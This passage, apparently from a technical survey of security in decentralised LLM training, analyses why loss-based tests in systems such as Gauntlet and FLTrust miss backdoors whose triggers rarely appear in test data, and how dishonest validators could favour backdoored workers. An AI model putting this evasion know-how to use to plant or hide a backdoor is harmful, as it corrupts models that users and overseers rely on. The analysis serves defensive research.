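A dishonest seller who recognises the inspector can send a good product to the inspector and bad ones to everyone else. A backdoor works the same way, because the test text will rarely contain the attacker's trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million test passages, and the backdoor raises the loss on such a passage by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too little to stand out in scores that vary from round to round. A worker who trains properly on its assigned text and adds a few examples with the trigger can therefore pass both of Gauntlet's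 data tests.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against one backdoor attack, in which clients train on examples with a trigger and then greatly enlarge their updates. FLTrust withstood it, as expected, because the server removes the enlargement. They designed their adaptive attack to make the model worse in general, so it doesn't show whether FLTrust would withstand a backdoor designed to evade it. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that remain in decentralised training.

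Huang, Shao and Baluta found in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) that a planted signal can also survive robust aggregation. Clients hid a watermark in small, consistent shifts to detect later misuse by a dishonest server.

More test data would not solve the problem unless the tester could guess the trigger. The loss also only measures how well a model predicts the text in the sample. A test on English web pages cannot detect damage to the model's Portuguese, and a test that checks only whether answers are correct does not measure anything else in the response.

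### Validators who may cheat

FLTrust and SENTINEL assume that whoever does the testing is honest. That assumption is unsafe in an open run on a blockchain, because validators are strangers too and may have workers of their own to promote.

Bittensor requires validators to deposit cryptocurrency, which they can lose if they cheat, and combines the scores of several validators. Combining the scores is again an unfair-rating problem, with deposits in place of reputations. The majority assumption now applies to deposited money, so fake accounts don't help an attacker unless the attacker funds them.

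In the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues describe in 2025, however, the validator with the largest deposit chose the list of workers whose updates entered the model and supplied the copy of the model that newcomers downloaded. A dishonest validator could have filled all 15 places on that list with its own accounts. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and say that later versions could decentralise it.

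Other participants could have noticed a crude fraud, because everyone on the network can see the workers' updates. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the loss test and compare the results with the published scores. That check would not reveal a validator that favours workers with a backdoor, because their updates do improve the loss.

SENTINEL has a similar weakness if the people who run the verifiers are strangers. In its most realistic test, the verifiers ran on trainers, which is what both SENTINEL and Agora call the machines that pass data between stages. Agora's Authorizer admits trainers as well as workers, so the organizers of a run that added SENTINEL's checks would have to reserve the trainer role for people they already trust.
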